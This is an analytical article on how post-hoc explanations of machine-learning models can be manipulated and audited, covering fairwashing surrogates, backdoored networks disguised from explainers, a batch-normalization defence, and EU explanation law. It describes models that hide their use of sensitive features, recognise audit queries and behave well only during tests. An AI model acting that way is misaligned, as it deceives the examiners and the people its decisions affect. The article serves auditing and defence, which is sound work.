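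A company can also offer a simple stand-in for its model, called a surrogate, that looks fairer than the model itself. Researchers call this fairwashing. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) trained surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the original models. The surrogates still agreed with the originals on more than 92% of cases in the Adult income data and more than 81% in COMPAS. Agreement was about as high for people the company did not have in mind when it built the surrogate, so high agreement is not evidence that the company is being honest.

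Even an honest surrogate understates unfairness. Suppose a model accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogate copies 90% of the acceptances and 90% of the refusals in both groups. It accepts $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of men and 42% of women, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can rule out fairwashing completely while the original model is unfair. The paper's detector checks whether the surrogate's mistakes differ between the groups, and separated deliberate fairwashing from honest surrogates on three data sets. A company that knew about the detector could evade it only with a surrogate that still showed a gap of more than ten points.

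### Someone who can query the model

Le Merrer and Trédan also estimated how many queries an outsider would need to find an inconsistent pair. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, took 50 applicants, and replaced each applicant's employment status, sex and marital status (one entry), age, and foreigner status with those of each of the other 49. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four entries and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

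If each pair exposes the model with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ pairs all fail to expose it is $(1-p)^n$. Getting this below 1% takes 107 pairs at the higher rate and 1,704 at the lower one. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which don't match this formula but are of the same order of magnitude. A company could also block a user who sends hundreds of nearly identical applications.

Le Merrer and Trédan take these figures as a sign that detection is hard. However, nobody had built the networks to discriminate, and the rates are low mainly because the four entries seldom decided the outcome. A few pairs would be enough to expose a bank that refused most women because they are women. Detection is hard when a model discriminates rarely, or only against people with an unusual combination of features.

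An examiner who can query the model and obtain the company's maps can run a perturbation test on them without access to the weights. Heo and colleagues' manipulated map failed such a test, but a false map can pass one.

Queries also let an examiner compute attributions independently. If the service returns probabilities, the examiner can estimate each slope by slightly raising one input at a time. This takes about a dozen extra queries for a table with a dozen columns. A term that the developer added to every logit doesn't affect these slopes. A photograph with 150,528 pixel values would need that many queries, so for images the examiner has to alter whole regions instead.

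LIME and SHAP also work at this level, and the main danger is a model that recognises their queries. Carmichael and Scheirer designed a check for anomalous answers to catch such models, but *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports that a manipulated model can escape it. An examiner who finds no anomaly therefore can't conclude that the explanations are sound.

### Someone who has the weights

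An examiner who has the weights can choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference input, instead of leaving those choices to the company. The examiner can also explain the difference between logits, as in DiffGradCAM, and look for parts that an ordinary network would not have.

An examiner cannot tell from the weights what a network was like before someone retrained it. The networks of Heo and colleagues had an ordinary architecture, and adding noise to their weights did not expose the retraining. An examiner would have to notice that the maps do badly in tests, which can be done by querying the network, without access to its weights.

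A backdoored network misbehaves when a hidden trigger is present. Access to the weights matters most in this case, because an examiner who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by querying the network. Noppel and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can disguise a backdoored network from explanation methods.

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, propose a defence against such networks that needs no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. It concerns batch normalization, a step that many image networks apply after each convolutional layer. For each feature map with activations $Z$ it computes

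$$Z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{Z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta .$$

Training stores the averages $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ and learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 backdoored networks with their clean originals. The backdoor had changed the normalization layers, and the other weights changed more when the normalization layers were missing or when $\gamma$ and $\beta$ could not learn. They concluded that these parameters store part of the backdoor. Their defence throws away all four stored values and uses the mean and variance of the images that the network is currently processing:

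$$\hat X_c = \frac{X_c - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}} .$$

They tested it on three kinds of backdoor, in which the trigger changes the heatmap, the prediction, or both. They report that the share of triggered images given the attacker's chosen label fell by about 99%, and the mean squared error between the original and backdoored networks' maps fell by about 91%.

The second figure depends on the method and on how one measures the difference. For CIFAR-10 and the backdoor that changes only the heatmap, the table gives the distance from the original network's map on triggered images, before and after the defence. Each column covers networks that the attacker had trained with that measure. Relevance-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights the feature maps by their LRP relevance.

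| Method | Mean squared error | Structural dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.13 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 → 0.05 | 0.57 → 0.25 |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.28 → 0.02 | 0.55 → 0.17 |

The defence restored the Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM maps quite well and the plain gradient maps much less. In the networks of the first column, it lowered accuracy on triggered images by 3 to 9 points. It did worse on a set of traffic signs where the attacker had targeted gradient maps. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 80% to 10% for one backdoor, and another still succeeded on 57% of images. With Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, no backdoor that targeted the prediction succeeded on the traffic signs.

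The defence works only for networks that have batch normalization, and Kadir and colleagues found that networks without it are just as easy to attack. It works best when the network processes more than five images at a time. They did not test it on the kind of network Heo and colleagues produced, whose maps are false for every image.

### Someone who also has the training data and the history

An auditor who has the training data can use remedies that keep explanations on the data manifold, such as projecting a gradient onto the tangent space or drawing values for SHAP's unknown features from realistic cases. For an image model, other photographs of the same kind could stand in for the training data, but for a bank's customers there may be no substitute for the bank's own records.

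The history consists of the training code, its settings and any earlier versions of the network. An auditor would see a penalty on the heatmaps in the code, and by comparing versions would see that the maps changed while accuracy barely moved. This is evidence about intent, which no test of the finished network can establish, but it can be ambiguous. For example, Dimanov and colleagues used a penalty to hide a network's use of gender, and a developer could plausibly describe the same penalty as an attempt to make the network fairer.

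The examiner can also train several new networks with the declared code and data and check whether the supplied network's maps fall outside the range of theirs. One retrained network would not be enough, because honestly trained networks with similar accuracy can have quite different maps. A developer could also give a false account of how the network was trained, which the examiner would discover only by repeating the training. For a large team's system, this may cost more than any regulator can spend.

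### The case against explanations from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that someone in a dispute should not rely on the other side's post-hoc explanations at all. It distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refused loan. The argument is about decisions on individual people from tabular data, and a reader can accept some of its steps and reject others.

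Lawmakers want explanations so that people can trust a system, contest a decision or do better next time. A false explanation serves none of these purposes, but an explanation can be useful without being complete. A bank customer who learns of one change that really would get an application approved can act on it, even if the bank leaves out everything else.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that the provider of an explanation has no incentive to supply a true one. A bank that expects a lawsuit would rather give an account that nobody can contest. Although the bank has a reputation to protect, they say that explanations build trust when the exchange continues over time and the recipient can test them, and a refused applicant usually gets a single letter. A legal penalty for false explanations would deter the bank only if somebody could prove that the explanation was false.

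The most contentious step is their claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. If so, the bank doesn't have to lie, because it can pick whichever plausible explanation suits it. They illustrate this with ordinary models that nobody had manipulated:

- For one person in the Adult income data and one fixed model, SHAP gave a large attribution to age, while a method based on counterfactuals (changes that would alter the decision) ranked capital gains highest.
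- In the German Credit data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients on whom they agreed.
- On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

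Most of this evidence is bar charts for individual people, and the paper does not measure how often the conflict would matter in a dispute. The more important objection is that some explanations can be wrong even when several are acceptable. SHAP and a counterfactual method answer different questions, so they may disagree and both be right. But changing only the race entry either changes the decision or does not, and an explanation that implies the wrong answer is false. A regulator could also prescribe the method, its settings and the reference data, which would remove much of the bank's choice. The bank would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner could hardly object to the choice of an accurate model.

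To find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner has to be able to query the model. With that access, the examiner can test directly for discrimination, for instance by comparing the model's decisions for men and women on independent data, so the explanation becomes redundant.

This is convincing when the examiner knows what to look for. It is less convincing for a photograph or an X-ray, where an unexpected printed tag might decide the result and a map might draw the examiner's attention to it. Bordt and colleagues object to explanations supplied by the interested party, but they allow examiners to run tests that resemble explanation methods if the examiners design and run those tests themselves. If an examiner runs the attribution method, the bank no longer chooses the explainer and reference data. The bank could still have trained the model to give false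 maps, however, so the examiner would still have to check the result.

### Proof of fairness, debugging aid or neither

Some researchers have proposed post-hoc explanations as a way to meet legal duties. These explanations work for any model, however complicated, and the company does not have to publish the model. They also give the affected person information about their own case, whereas a statistical test gives only an average over a group.

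However, a map that gives a sensitive feature no weight does not prove that a model is fair. Developers have shown repeatedly that they can push the attribution for a sensitive feature to zero while the network still uses it, and a model can also discriminate through other columns. A map that does highlight race is more reliable, since a company has no reason to fabricate that result. It still needs confirming, because some methods credit features that are only correlated with the ones the model uses, and others highlight a watermark even in networks that ignore it.

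Bordt and colleagues consider explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery when the people involved share a goal. A developer who suspects a fault from a map can check the suspicion on new data and loses little if it is wrong. But a shared goal within the team is not enough if the network came from elsewhere. A hospital that uses heatmaps to debug a downloaded pretrained network also relies on the supplier's honesty.

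One proposed alternative to post-hoc explanations is a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from the model. Bordt and colleagues recommend such models wherever the public is unwilling to give a company any discretion, though they acknowledge that this may hold back innovation. They knew of no research on whether such models resist manipulation.

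The loan model of Anders and colleagues gives some reason for caution. It is a logistic regression, which is usually considered interpretable, yet an examiner who read its manipulated weights would conclude that gender hardly mattered. An examiner who thought to check could discover the manipulation by noticing that taxes are always 40% of income, which is much easier than finding a false map in a deep network.

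The other proposed replacement is to test the model's behaviour directly, which avoids the problem of interpreting a map. However, these tests find only what the tester thinks to test for, and a model that recognises tests can behave well during them. Using real decisions that the company has already made avoids the problem of the model recognising tests, but it requires records of who was refused.

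### What European law requires

As of December 2026, several EU laws give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and two of them apply across many sectors. The newer of the two is the AI Act. Its Article 86, as given in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system affects someone significantly and, in their view, adversely. The system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

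It is unclear when people can start using this right. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so the article appears to have applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. A company could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, though an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

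Article 86 does not require explanations to be faithful in the technical sense. It doesn't mention attribution methods or set a test that an explanation must pass. Its requirement that explanations be "meaningful" could be interpreted as ruling out false ones. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a bank that has bought a manipulated network from a supplier may pass on false explanations in good faith.

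The older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues wrote that the meaning of this requirement was unsettled and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide it. The Court did so in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

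The Court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

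This comes closer to requiring faithfulness than Article 86 does, because a company that describes principles it did not apply has not met the duty. An authority can also change the data and run the model again to check the kind of explanation the Court suggested. But the Court did not say how to test an explanation, or what counts as a true account of a neural network. In the manipulated loan model, the large gradient for income is calculated correctly, and the ruling leaves open whether a bank would break the law by presenting it as the reason for a refusal.
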